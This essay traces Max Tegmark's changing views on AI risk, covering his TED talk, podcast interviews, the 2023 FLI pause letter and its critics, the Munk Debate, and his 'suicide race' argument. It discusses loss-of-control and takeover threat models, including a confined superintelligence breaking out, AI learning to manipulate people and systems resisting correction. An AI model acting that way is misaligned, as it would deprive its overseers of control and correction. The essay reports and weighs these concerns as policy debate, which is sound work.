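Tegmark built his TED talk around Tallinn's rocket comparison, covering AI's power, how to steer it and where to go with it. In Amara's transcript of the talk, *How to get empowered, not overpowered, by AI*, he gave no date of his own for AGI. He said that Rodney Brooks expected it to take hundreds of years, while Demis Hassabis was trying to get there much sooner. In surveys, most AI researchers agreed with Hassabis and expected AGI "within decades".

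He was optimistic about the outcome only if people won the "wisdom race" with their own technology, a race he had described in 2015, and he called this "a big if." He said that stumbling into AGI unprepared would probably be the biggest mistake in human history and might bring a global dictatorship or even extinction. To show that harm doesn't require malice, he cited the West African black rhino, which humans wiped out because they were smarter and had other goals.

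His remedy was to plan ahead, because people might get only one try with AGI. They had learned to live with fire and cars by having accidents and then inventing fire extinguishers and seat belts. He wanted developers to copy NASA, which worked through everything that could go wrong with Apollo 11 before launching it. He asked for far more safety research, measures against inequality, and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons like the bans on biological and chemical weapons. He didn't ask anyone to build AGI more slowly. He said that "low-tech is suicide" from a cosmic perspective, and he mentioned doing without much better technology only as a bad option, as he had in *Life 3.0*.

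Tegmark also told the audience that a recent poll of his showed most people wanted humanity to build superintelligence. He was apparently referring to the survey on FLI's website, whose respondents were self-selected, so "most people" overstated the result.

### The 80,000 Hours interview of 2022

Four years later, Tegmark was gloomier when Robert Wiblin interviewed him for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice to people who want to do good. The interview took place in May 2022 and came out that July as episode 133 (Wiblin and Harris, 2022).

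Google had just announced PaLM, a language model that could answer a question about the capital of the state to the east of "this mountain with the faces on it". To do so, it had to work out that the mountain is Mount Rushmore, which is in South Dakota, that the state to the east is Minnesota, and that Minnesota's capital is Saint Paul. Tegmark thought many researchers in 2015 would have called this impossible without a breakthrough in logical reasoning. But engineers had simply taken a network of simulated neurons with hundreds of billions of adjustable "knobs" and had a computer keep turning them until the answers improved. Most of the remaining progress came from more data and computing power.

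Tegmark called this "the worst-case scenario". He had hoped that such abilities would be harder to achieve, leaving more time for safety work, and that people would understand the systems that had them. Neither had happened, and the method was easy enough for many companies to copy.

Even so, he didn't think AGI was close. He thought it would probably arrive "in our lifetime", unless a nuclear war or an engineered virus came first. Wiblin asked why a model that talks like a person might not be only a few years away. Tegmark replied that there was still "quite a ways to go". The models were still fairly dumb, he said, and one had failed to multiply 11 by 13 for him the day before.

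Wiblin also asked whether companies might keep AI aligned just by making their products do what they wanted at each stage. Tegmark said that was possible but gave it less than a 50 per cent chance. Dedicated safety research could still succeed where ordinary product development failed, so the figure doesn't mean that he thought catastrophe more likely than not.

Tegmark would still have worried if the companies had succeeded in making AI obedient, since an obedient machine is only as safe as whoever commands it. He pointed out that engineers have made sure hydrogen bombs don't explode by themselves, but the officers of a Soviet submarine once nearly launched a nuclear strike. Vasily Arkhipov stopped them, and it was by chance that he was on that submarine rather than one of the three others in the group. Tegmark therefore wanted what he called "multiscale alignment", in which the incentives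 of machines, people, companies and governments are all aligned with the wellbeing of humanity.

AI companies worried him most. He said his optimism had peaked while he was writing the last chapter of *Life 3.0*, and that in hindsight the conferences had woken a "sleeping bear". In his account, the industry realised that regulation might follow and began steering discussion towards subjects that didn't threaten its profits, such as racial bias in training data. He compared this with the tobacco companies' long campaign against the evidence on lung cancer. His most recent example was the European Union's AI Act, which legislators were then negotiating. Lobbyists wanted it to exempt general-purpose systems. A small European firm using an American model would then be responsible for whatever the model did, even though the firm couldn't inspect it. Tegmark had gone to the European Parliament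 to argue against the exemption.

The AI Act is a concrete case of companies protecting themselves. Tegmark also claimed that companies diverted researchers from talking about extinction. He relied on remarks people had made to him and on a paper by Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla, which compares Big Tech's funding of academics with Big Tobacco's. But some researchers simply thought that present harms mattered more, as Dan Weld had said in 2017 when discussing the Asilomar Principles.

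Tegmark's advice still hardly differed from what he had said at TED. "It's not feasible to slow down the progress in capability," he told Wiblin, but it was very feasible to speed up safety. FLI had just launched fellowships for young safety researchers, with money from Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Tegmark's own group at MIT was trying to extract knowledge from neural networks in a form that people can check. Its software had worked out all 100 physics equations in a test from tables of numbers generated with them. He hoped to do something similar with AI in general, by letting a black box learn a task and then putting what it had learned into a system that people understand. He found it hard to imagine that humanity would decide to stop for a while to make the black boxes safe.

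### The conversation with Lex Fridman in 2023

Ten months after that interview, FLI asked for such a stop. Tegmark defended the request on the Lex Fridman Podcast in April 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4.

Tegmark gives his shortest explanation in *Connecting AI to the internet is a big mistake*, a transcript of part of the conversation. Events had not gone as he and his colleagues had hoped. AI had become capable faster than many people expected, while policymaking and technical safety research had moved more slowly than expected. He said that much of this research had depended on large language models falling short of AGI, so that developers would have to build something easier to understand, which might even be able to prove that it was safe.

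He now compared AI development to an out-of-control train. According to Video Highlight's summary of the episode, he thought the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 had come from a few small fixes rather than a fundamental redesign. He also pointed to obvious inefficiencies in how such models store facts. If small fixes can improve the models this much and many remain to be made, further improvements may also come quickly.

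Tegmark said that if a company built AGI very soon, as a black box, he was "very confident they're going to lose control". He was also "quite confident" that people could solve the control problem and reap all the benefits of AI, but not at the current speed.

Fridman asked Tegmark about Sam Altman's alternative, which was to release weak systems early and often, learn from them, and halt when they show signs of human-level intelligence. Tegmark replied that developers had already done several things that safety researchers had long warned against. Researchers had warned against teaching AI to write code, because that is the first step towards recursive self-improvement, and against connecting it to the internet. Stuart Russell had argued against letting it learn how to manipulate people. Since developers did all of these anyway, it is harder to believe that they would halt at the next warning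 sign.

Tegmark blamed "Moloch" for AI executives carrying on despite their own worries. He took the name from an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander and used it for situations in which everyone follows their own incentives and ends up worse off. He said that Altman and Hassabis had both acknowledged great risks and wanted to slow down once AI became frightening, but that commercial pressure was pushing them to go faster than they liked. An executive who slowed down alone would lose ground to competitors, and shareholders could find a replacement. Public pressure on every company at once would let them slow down together.

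This account is generous to the executives. Someone can want to slow down later, when things get scary, and still go at full speed now, and competition is a convenient excuse for anyone who would rather not stop. Tegmark had given Wiblin a less flattering explanation. Nobody becomes head of a tobacco company while believing that smoking is terrible, he said, so the people in charge sincerely hold the beliefs their company needs. Which explanation is closer to the truth matters a great deal to the campaign, because leaders who feel trapped should welcome a pause that also binds their rivals, whereas leaders who got the job because they believe in going ahead will fight it.

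Tegmark also talked with Fridman about the deaths of his parents. Sorting through their belongings had made him ask whether the things people spend years on are worth it, and he had concluded that he should do only what he enjoys or what matters to humanity. His father had once sent him a line from Dante about following one's own path and letting people talk. All this may have made him more willing to take up an unpopular cause, but it doesn't explain why he chose to campaign for a pause.

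### When, how hard, and whom to persuade

Tegmark's forecast is the hardest of these changes to measure, because he gave no year in any of the three conversations. "In our lifetime" was no bolder in 2022 than the median guess at Asilomar, which was 2047, the year Tegmark turns 80. His timeline shortened between May 2022, when he thought there was still quite a way to go, and April 2023, when he feared AGI would arrive very soon. He can fairly say that AI advanced faster than many people expected, but nobody can check how much faster it advanced than he had forecast himself.

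His estimate of how hard AI is to control changed much less. In 2018 he already said that a machine has to understand people's goals, adopt them and keep them, and that a confined superintelligence might break out. In 2022 he thought the problem might take decades to solve, as safety researchers had said in 2015. He grew more pessimistic about the kind of system people would have to control, since nobody understands how the successful ones work. He also came to doubt that there would be enough time to solve the problem.

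The biggest change was in whom he tried to persuade. At the Puerto Rico and Asilomar conferences he had focused on researchers and executives, assuming that people who understood the danger would act on it. By 2022 he was lobbying European legislators because he no longer trusted companies to restrain themselves. In 2023 he said that the most important executives already understood the danger and still couldn't stop, so there was little point in explaining it to them again. He needed the public to put pressure on all these groups.

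Tegmark's recollections are not always reliable. He told Wiblin that a New Year's resolution on 1 January 2015, to stop complaining about anything he wasn't trying to fix, led him to start FLI and hold the Puerto Rico conference. But FLI was by then almost a year old and the conference opened the next day, so he has probably misremembered the year.

He also made his earlier self sound more carefree than he was. Looking back on 2017, he joked to Wiblin that with so many talented people working on the problem, "What could possibly go wrong?" Yet most of the futures in his new book were unpleasant, and a year later he was telling the TED audience about that big if. The suggestion that black boxes took the field by surprise also needs qualifying. One of his favourite examples in the TED talk was AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that ignored 3,000 years of human wisdom about Go and learned by playing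 against itself. He was most impressed that it had beaten the researchers who had spent decades handcrafting game-playing programs. He knew in 2018 that learning could beat careful design, at least in board games, though he may not have expected the same to hold for language and reasoning.

### More than urgency

By 2022, Tegmark had already stated nearly every premise of his 2023 campaign, which gives some support to the view that his beliefs stayed the same and he only became more worried about the time left. In a 2015 Scientific American interview, *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*, he compared humanity to ants whose anthill stands on land that a hydroelectric plant is about to flood. He said that whoever built superhuman intelligence first would gain huge power over everyone's future without a single vote, and he thought such machines might exist in 20, 50 or 100 years.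 In *Life 3.0* he described rival groups that neglect security to catch up with each other. In 2022 he explained to Wiblin how the nuclear arms race had trapped both sides in a situation that neither wanted, and how a company replaces a chief executive who puts conscience before sales.

He had also campaigned before. He and Russell had worked on *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film about tiny killer drones, and more than a million people watched it. In his TED talk, he argued for a ban on autonomous weapons, citing biologists who had pushed for a ban on biological ones. In his conversation with Fridman, he again cited biologists, who had held back from risky genetic work in the 1970s, but this time to argue for a pause in general AI.

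Tegmark was now asking for a pause, which he had earlier called infeasible. Urgency alone doesn't explain that step, because someone who kept the 2022 strategy and only felt more pressed for time would have asked for more fellowships and bigger grants. Something must have changed his mind about what was politically possible, most likely the public's reaction to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and then to GPT-4. If only outside pressure can get the companies out of their race, a pause becomes possible once enough outsiders are alarmed.

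His tone about machines replacing people had also changed. In 2022 he still said that superintelligence might be an inspiring next stage in the development of life. In 2023 he told Fridman a story about Neanderthals who decide to breed *Homo sapiens* as clever helpers and dismiss a worried elder as a scaremonger because the babies are so cute. He said GPT-4 was one of those babies and asked why people couldn't have "a little bit of pride in our species". He was now openly taking the humans' side, whereas in *Life 3.0* he had discussed rule by machines as something readers might reasonably choose. Even before this change, he had never wanted AI to wipe people out, and in 2018 he had insisted that those who object to human extinction should have a say.

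Later in 2023, no pause had happened and Tegmark still wanted one. But he considered the letter a success because it had helped make worrying about AI mainstream, according to The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous AI pause letter still thinks a pause is needed*.

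## The March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause

The letter, which Tegmark counted as a success, is less than two pages long. FLI dated it 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and newspapers were covering it a week later. In 2015 and 2017 FLI had asked AI companies to support safety research and be careful, but this letter asked them to pause some of their work for six months.

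### The text, clause by clause

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute's open letter, quotes one of the Asilomar Principles, which says that people should plan for advanced AI with "commensurate care and resources". The letter says that nobody is doing this planning and that laboratories are in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that even their makers can't understand, predict or reliably control. It asks whether to let machines flood information channels with propaganda, to automate away all jobs, including the fulfilling ones, to develop nonhuman minds that might replace people, and to risk losing control of civilisation. It says "unelected tech leaders" shouldn't make these decisions. The main text doesn't use the words "superintelligence" or "extinction".

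After its questions, the letter sets a general condition that developers should build powerful AI systems only once people are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. Taken alone, this condition has no end date and is far more demanding than a six-month pause. It resembles the condition Tegmark had set for superintelligence in *Life 3.0* and the prohibition that FLI asked for in 2025. But in 2023 the signatories used it only to support their much smaller request for a six-month pause.

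The signatories also quoted OpenAI in support of a pause. In a recent statement on AGI, the company had written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced developers to limit how fast they increased their computing power. "We agree," the signatories replied. "That point is now." This was clever but a little unfair, because a limit on the rate of growth still allows each model to be bigger than the last, while a pause at GPT-4 does not.

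The letter called on "all AI labs" to pause, although only a few could train anything stronger than GPT-4. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (31 March 2023), the Future of Life Institute explained that it meant "a very small pool of actors". Under the proposed pause, companies could keep selling systems they had already released, and anyone could continue AI research on systems no stronger than GPT-4.

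The vaguest part of the letter was its threshold, "more powerful than GPT-4", which the signatories didn't define. FLI's staff suggested afterwards that regulators could use the total computation in a training run as a proxy for power. But OpenAI had withheld that figure from its technical report on GPT-4, so outsiders couldn't tell what the limit would be. A limit on computation would also not cover improvements that don't need more of it, such as the small fixes Tegmark discussed with Lex Fridman.

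The pause was to last "at least" six months, and the signatories named no event that would end it. They wanted it to be "public and verifiable" and to include all the key developers. Verifying such a pause requires knowing who owns large collections of AI chips and what they are training. The letter listed oversight of "large pools of computational capability" among the things developers and policymakers should work on during the pause, so for the first six months verification would have depended mostly on what the companies disclosed.

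The letter called on governments to "step in and institute a moratorium" if the laboratories didn't agree to a pause quickly. It named no country and set no deadline, but the demand was a large change for FLI, whose earlier statements on general AI had relied on researchers and companies to restrain themselves.

Laboratories and independent experts were to spend the pause writing shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The protocols were meant to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". That is the standard of proof in a criminal trial, and nobody knew how to meet it for a large neural network. A footnote cites the OECD's AI principles as a precedent, but they set a weaker standard, requiring only that a system pose no "unreasonable safety risk". Meanwhile, researchers were to make existing systems more accurate, interpretable and trustworthy,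 among other things. The signatories also wanted new regulators, watermarks to distinguish real from synthetic media, audits and certification, legal liability for harm caused by AI, public money for safety research, and institutions that could cope with the economic and political disruption AI would cause. FLI's staff admitted that all this would take longer than six months.

To show that a pause was possible, the signatories listed human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research (which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them) and eugenics as practices that society had stopped. FLI's staff added the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, where biologists who had halted some of their own experiments agreed on rules for resuming them. Those biologists are a good precedent for a temporary halt that didn't ruin a field, but they were mostly academics,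 with no products on sale and no investors expecting new ones.

### Who wrote it and who signed

FLI's staff wrote the letter in consultation with Stuart Russell, the heads of several AI organisations, and Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks. The other signatories took no part in drafting and learned of the letter only when FLI asked them to sign. Tegmark, FLI's president, helped lead the effort and then became its public face. Reporters often called him the author, though the institute gives him less credit. All five of FLI's founders signed.

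Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. The total had reached 27,565 by 5 May and passed 30,000 within a year. The historian Yuval Noah Harari also signed, along with the economist Daron Acemoglu and the physicist John Hopfield, who both won Nobel prizes in 2024. A few research scientists at DeepMind signed too, one of them FLI's co-founder Viktoriya Krakovna. Demis Hassabis, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who could have carried out the pause, did not sign, though Hassabis had signed the mild letter of 2015.

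Some of the early signatures were false, including those of Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, and Xi Jinping, the president of China, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. FLI said that someone had shared the letter on social media before its planned release, and that people had maliciously added other people's names before the staff were ready. It then began checking each new signature. The mistake was embarrassing for an institute asking companies for a verifiable pause, but it affected few of the prominent names. Some genuine signatories had reservations, and FLI replied that it had never expected full agreement.

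### Hype and present harms

The letter's first footnote cites a 2021 paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, as part of the research showing that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" poses profound risks. In that paper, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell argued that language models string likely words together without understanding them, and that larger models absorb more of the prejudice in their training text. They didn't think AI with such intelligence existed, and they publicly objected to this use of their work.

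The four agreed with some of the recommendations, such as watermarking, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, as quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They attributed the harm to the people and corporations that deploy automated systems. In the DAIR Institute's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they asked regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. A company whose product is seen as a dangerous mind can market it as powerful and blame it when something goes wrong. Public attention is also limited, and a legislator who spends the year on runaway AI has less time to deal with welfare software that wrongly turns people away.

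Mitchell also said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter put forward priorities that benefited FLI's supporters. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said. The Musk Foundation was a major donor to FLI and had given it about $4.2 million in 2021.

FLI's staff replied that present and future harms both matter and that work on one doesn't exclude work on the other. They listed discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power among the harms they cared about, and pointed to their work on the EU's AI Act. They have a fair case on the policies, because most of what the signatories wanted from governments, such as audits, liability and new regulators, would help against a biased hiring program as much as against a future superintelligence. But the letter doesn't mention discrimination,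 and FLI brought it up only after the complaint.

FLI's staff responded to the charge of hype by saying that they might be wrong about AGI, but that the consequences would be profound if they were right. The models that came after GPT-4 were much more capable, and calling powerful AI "imagined" looked less reasonable every year. This progress doesn't resolve the worry about attention, which would hold even if every claim about future machines were true.

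The four authors also explained the letter by saying that FLI is a longtermist organisation, meaning one that gives great moral weight to the distant future. Axbom (2023) quotes their description of its ideal, a future in which people "become radically enhanced posthumans, colonize space, and create trillions of digital people". This describes some passages in *Life 3.0* fairly well. But nothing the signatories asked for depends on such a future, since someone who cares only about people alive today has just as much reason to worry about losing control of AI.

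### LeCun and Ng reject the premise

LeCun said he had not signed because he disagreed with the premise. In April 2023 he discussed the letter online with Andrew Ng, co-founder of Google Brain and the teaching company Coursera, under the title *Why the 6-month AI Pause is a Bad Idea*. LeCun thought that language models lacked a proper understanding of the physical world and couldn't plan, so human-level AI would need designs nobody had yet invented. He compared asking how to make it safe to asking engineers in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. He was willing to let governments regulate products but not research. Ng thought a moratorium would delay real benefits in education and health care and set a terrible precedent, because governments would be halting a technology they didn't understand.

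Ng's point about benefits is weaker than it seems, because the pause would have applied only to training systems more powerful than GPT-4. A school or hospital could have spent those six months learning to use the models it already had. The signatories called such a period an "AI summer".

The turbojet comparison is harder to answer. Engineers made jet aircraft safe largely by building them, finding out what broke and fixing it. If AI develops in the same way, safety rules written before the dangerous systems exist will probably be the wrong ones. But Tegmark had said in his TED talk that AGI might allow only one try. LeCun expected weak versions to come first and reveal the problems while people could still correct them. Companies released the next few models after GPT-4 without a catastrophe, which supports LeCun's view of those models. It is weaker evidence about systems able to resist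 correction, which were Tegmark's main concern.

### Yudkowsky asks for more

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had signed the 2015 letter, refused to sign this one because he believed the signatories were understating the danger and asking for too little. He respected them and thought a six-month moratorium was better than none. But in an essay for Time, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, he wrote that building a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like present conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth.

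Eliezer Yudkowsky instead proposed an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. States would shut down the big computing clusters, track every AI chip sold and cap the computing power anyone could use in training. They would lower the cap over time, since better algorithms get more out of the same chips. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, others should be willing to destroy it by airstrike.

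In 2022 Tegmark had thought that the control problem might take decades to solve, which supports Yudkowsky's objection that six months was too short. Anyone who accepted that estimate could not also expect the pause to make the next generation of AI safe. Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, still signed. One reason to sign was that even a short pause would show that another was possible. Companies and governments would have practised stopping and begun to build ways to check on one another. Calling for airstrikes at the outset would also have lost many of the professors who signed.

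### Enforcement, and who would gain

Many people who took the risks seriously still thought a pause was unworkable. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and LeCun, left Google that spring to warn about AI, but he thought the call made no sense because "the research will happen in China if it doesn't happen here", as quoted by Mollman (2023) in *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*. Aidan Gomez, head of the AI company Cohere, said it was "not plausibly implementable". Mollman (2023) had reported in March that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would not commit to a pause. Pichai called the matter a collective action problem, which is what Tegmark meant by Moloch. He guessed that the people behind the letter intended it as a conversation starter.

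Tegmark's answer was to stop every laboratory at once, and he was more hopeful that governments could enforce this. In an interview that September (Albergotti, 2023, *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*), he compared AI chips to enriched uranium. Very few companies make them, and a large data centre uses megawatts of power and is visible from space. Governments could make chip sellers identify their big customers, as banks must. He thought lobbyists exaggerated the problem of China, because its government had restrained its own technology companies more than the American government had and was terrified that one of them might build a superintelligence and overthrow it. A ban on the largest training runs therefore looks feasible in principle, but it would have taken far longer than a few weeks to arrange, and the signatories had asked for an immediate pause.

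A pause could also help companies that were behind. Spinellis, in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, observed that the call was aimed mainly at OpenAI. OpenAI would stop improving its best model while other companies, including several that employed signatories, improved theirs. If the leader stopped for six months and a rival twelve months behind kept training up to the permitted level, the gap would fall to six months.

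Musk made this suspicion easy to believe. He had left OpenAI on bad terms in 2018. On 9 March, about two weeks before the letter's date, he registered a new AI company, xAI, which he announced in July. In June he told a conference in France that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" and had only wanted to put his view on record.

FLI's staff replied that six months was too short for anyone to catch up, and that nobody "wins" by launching an uncontrollable system. Later releases support them on timing. Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023 and Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024. These were among the first models whose makers could show them beating GPT-4 on most standard tests. The strongest rivals therefore needed roughly nine months to a year, and a company starting from nothing, as Musk's was, needed longer. Spinellis was right that a pause would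 have narrowed OpenAI's lead, but six months would not have erased it. Musk's motives are also weak evidence of why the other 30,000 people signed.

### After the letter

No laboratory paused in response. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time. For a while, then, the company was doing something close to what the signatories wanted, though for its own reasons and with nobody verifying it. He also complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. OpenAI kept working on other products, and its rivals hurried to catch up.

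The chief executives were more willing to sign a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on 30 May that Altman and Hassabis had signed it, along with Hinton and more than 350 others. The statement is more alarming than anything in the pause letter, but like FLI's 2015 letter, it did not commit its signatories to any action.

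Governments did more. The US Senate held hearings, and on 24 October Tegmark submitted a statement to one of the AI forums that Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had organised for senators (Tegmark (2023), in *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark*). Six days later President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with the government. In November Britain held the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries promised to cooperate on safe development. The European Parliament passed the AI Act in March 2024.

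It is hard to know how much of this the letter caused. The European Commission had already proposed the AI Act in 2021, and ChatGPT would have worried politicians even without FLI. The letter probably mattered most for the hearings and the summit, whose organisers needed to believe that respectable scientists were alarmed. None of these measures stopped a training run, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

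### The Munk Debate

At a public debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023, Tegmark and Bengio argued for the motion "Be it resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat". LeCun opposed it with Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute.

Bengio said he had long believed superhuman AI was far away, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 had changed his mind, and he now thought it might take five to twenty years. Tegmark described how human weapons had progressed from sticks to guns to bombs that kill millions, and argued that people should be humble about a technology more powerful than any of these. He said the risk was high enough to take seriously because nobody could show that superintelligence was impossible or sure to be safe. He repeatedly asked his opponents how probable they thought a catastrophe was.

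LeCun put the risk on a level with being wiped out by an asteroid. He accepted that machines would one day surpass people, but said that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, that engineers would make the machines docile, and that nobody would be stupid enough to build one they couldn't control. He also said that if bad people misused AI, good people would have better AI. Mitchell thought human-level machines were a long way off and called the fears ungrounded speculation that drew attention away from real harms. She pointed out that AI researchers had been predicting such machines since the 1960s and had been wrong. She also argued that a truly intelligent system would understand what people wanted from it.

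LeCun conceded a good deal here. If safety depends on nobody being stupid enough, it depends on every company and government in a hurry to be first, and Tegmark's whole case for the pause was that hurry makes people careless. Mitchell's last argument is weakened by the distinction Tegmark had drawn in his TED talk between understanding a person's goals and adopting them, since a confidence trickster understands a victim's wishes without sharing them. Her point about failed forecasts was stronger, and Tegmark's appeal to humility didn't rebut it. Many disasters can't be ruled out, but that doesn't establish how likely they are or how much people should give up to avoid them.

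Before the debate, 67 per cent of the audience agreed with the motion, 33 per cent disagreed, and 92 per cent said they might change their minds. Afterwards, 64 per cent agreed and 36 per cent disagreed. The side that gains support wins, so Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a three-point win for LeCun and Mitchell, although most of the audience still sided with Tegmark and Bengio. Munk Debates (2023) wrote in its summary that only 3 per cent had changed their opinions, but the net swing doesn't show how many people did, because switches in opposite directions cancel out.

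Even the three-point difference is doubtful. The voting system broke down at the end, a figure of 61 to 39 appeared briefly on the screen, and the organisers then collected votes by email. If fewer people answered the second poll than the first, who replied could easily explain the difference. The vote is better evidence that a Toronto audience was already worried than that either side persuaded anyone.

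### Tegmark's assessment after six months

"I was never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause," Tegmark told Albergotti in September 2023. He had mainly wanted to make it respectable to worry about AI. Many people were anxious, he said, but kept quiet for fear of being called Luddite scaremongers. He said the letter had succeeded beyond his hopes, because senators were holding hearings and people far outside the field were saying that "tech bros" shouldn't decide the future.

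So Pichai had guessed correctly. Tegmark did want the pause, and an honest campaigner can ask for more than he expects to get. Still, critics such as Gomez had put their effort into showing that an immediate halt was impractical, when Tegmark privately agreed that it was unlikely. His doubts also make the letter hard to judge by results. It completely failed to bring about a pause, but if the aim was to start a conversation, it could hardly have failed once newspapers around the world had reported it.

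Tegmark now had a more detailed plan, which was to create an AI equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration, the American agency that must approve a medicine before anyone can sell it. Companies would have to wait until they could show that a system met safety standards, which would create a pause. Albergotti objected that a dangerous AI already exists by the time anyone can test it. Tegmark again pointed to biology, where governments control some research as well as its products. When Albergotti raised the possibility that a laboratory leak had started the Covid pandemic, Tegmark said this was a reason for stronger rules, and that AI in the United States had none.

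He also wanted companies to be liable for the harm their systems did. He admitted that a lawsuit would come too late after human extinction, but he expected smaller disasters to come first and thought paying for those would teach companies to be careful. This brings him somewhat closer to LeCun, who also expected people to learn from early failures. Tegmark said that smaller, more efficient models made things "even more scary", like nuclear bombs that fit in a suitcase. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so he expected engineers to need much less hardware eventually. This is a serious problem for his own plan, because a limit on giant data centres would then stop working.

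Tegmark cited Metaculus, whose forecasters then expected AGI in 2026 and superintelligence within a year after that. He said he didn't know when it would happen, but thought it "quite likely that we're very close". He also cited a poll in which two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause, and argued that politicians only had to listen to their voters. A month later he told the Guardian that the world was watching "a race to the bottom that must be stopped", and Slashdot carried the remarks in *Humanity At Risk From AI 'Race To the Bottom'*.

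### The anniversary

Anthony Aguirre assessed the letter's results for FLI a year later in *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024). He applauded the executive order, the Bletchley summit and the AI Act, but wrote that the companies had, if anything, sped up. They had acknowledged the risks in interviews and before the Senate while spending billions on larger models and lobbying against regulation. Aguirre concluded that safety "will have to be imposed from the outside", and he addressed his assessment to lawmakers, whereas the 2023 letter had called on laboratories to act first and governments second.

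The Swedish writer Mathias Sundin, a member of his government's AI commission, marked the same date with a hostile essay in Quillette, *One Year Since the AI Pause Petition*. He argues, correctly, that being able to imagine something terrible doesn't mean it will happen. By March 2024 companies had trained models stronger than GPT-4 without the disasters people had imagined, but the signatories hadn't predicted a disaster within the year. They had asked developers to show that a system was safe before building it, as a drug company must. Sundin's principle instead puts the burden of proof on those who fear the harm. A year without a disaster doesn't show which rule is better, because that depends on whether people could recover from a mistake.

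Sundin also called Tegmark a prophet of certain doom. His evidence was a talk on Swedish public radio on 1 August 2023, in which Tegmark said he believed that the AI that people were trying to build would "probably annihilate all of humanity pretty soon". According to Sundin, Tegmark had added no "ifs or buts". The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who had signed the pause letter, checked the recording and disagreed in *What Max Tegmark really said about AI risk* (Haggstrom, 2024). The word "probably" is in the original Swedish, and less than half a minute later Tegmark asked what people could do to change direction. He went on to say that a superintelligence under human control would be like Christmas Day for anyone who loves research, and that it would quickly find cures for all diseases. He said his activism came partly from wanting to preserve these possibilities.

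Häggström is right that this isn't a prediction of certain doom. But "probably" normally means more likely than not, which is a stronger claim than the one Tegmark had needed to defend in Toronto five weeks earlier, that the danger was high enough to take seriously. The radio talk also shows that in the summer of 2023 he still wanted superintelligence, provided people could keep control of it.

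## The argument that the race to AGI is a suicide race

The loudest objection Tegmark heard to the pause letter was "But China!" People told him that if American companies stopped, Chinese companies would carry on and win. He replied a month after the letter in a Time essay, *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (Tegmark, 2023). The essay compared the reaction to AI with the film *Don't Look Up*, in which scientists know how to deflect an approaching asteroid but lobbyists and celebrity gossip get in their way. He thought people should be less afraid of losing control to Chinese minds than to alien digital minds that don't care about humans. He called the race to superintelligence "probably a suicide race whose only winner is 'it.'"

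Tegmark turned the phrase into a full argument in *The Hopium Wars* (October 2024), an essay on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. ("Hopium" is slang for hope used like a drug.) A month later he repeated the argument at Web Summit, a large technology conference in Lisbon, but dropped the word "probably". He told the opening-night audience that whoever gets AGI first "is going to lose control to this future machine species", according to Web Summit's *US and China will intervene to halt 'suicide race' of AGI*.

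Together, the essays and the Lisbon appearances give an argument with four premises:

1. AGI will lead quickly to superintelligence.
2. Nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence, and if companies keep racing, one of them will probably build AGI before anybody finds out.
3. The winner of the race will therefore lose control of what it has built, and everyone else will suffer the same fate.
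4. The American and Chinese governments both want to stay in power, so each has a selfish reason to stop its own companies.

Premise 3 follows from the first two and is the reason for calling the race suicidal. The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but in a suicide race both sides lose massively as soon as either one crosses the finish line. Premise 4 is a claim about politics, and a person could accept the other three and still expect governments to race out of fear or ignorance.

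### From AGI to superintelligence

Tegmark took the first premise from I. J. Good, and in the Time essay he also explained why progress would speed up. People have always used today's technology to build next year's. As AI gets closer to AGI, this work needs fewer people, and eventually none. The time AI takes to double in ability could then fall from years to weeks or hours. The only limit he recognised was physics, which allows a lump of matter to do about a quadrillion quintillion times more computing than the best machines of 2023.

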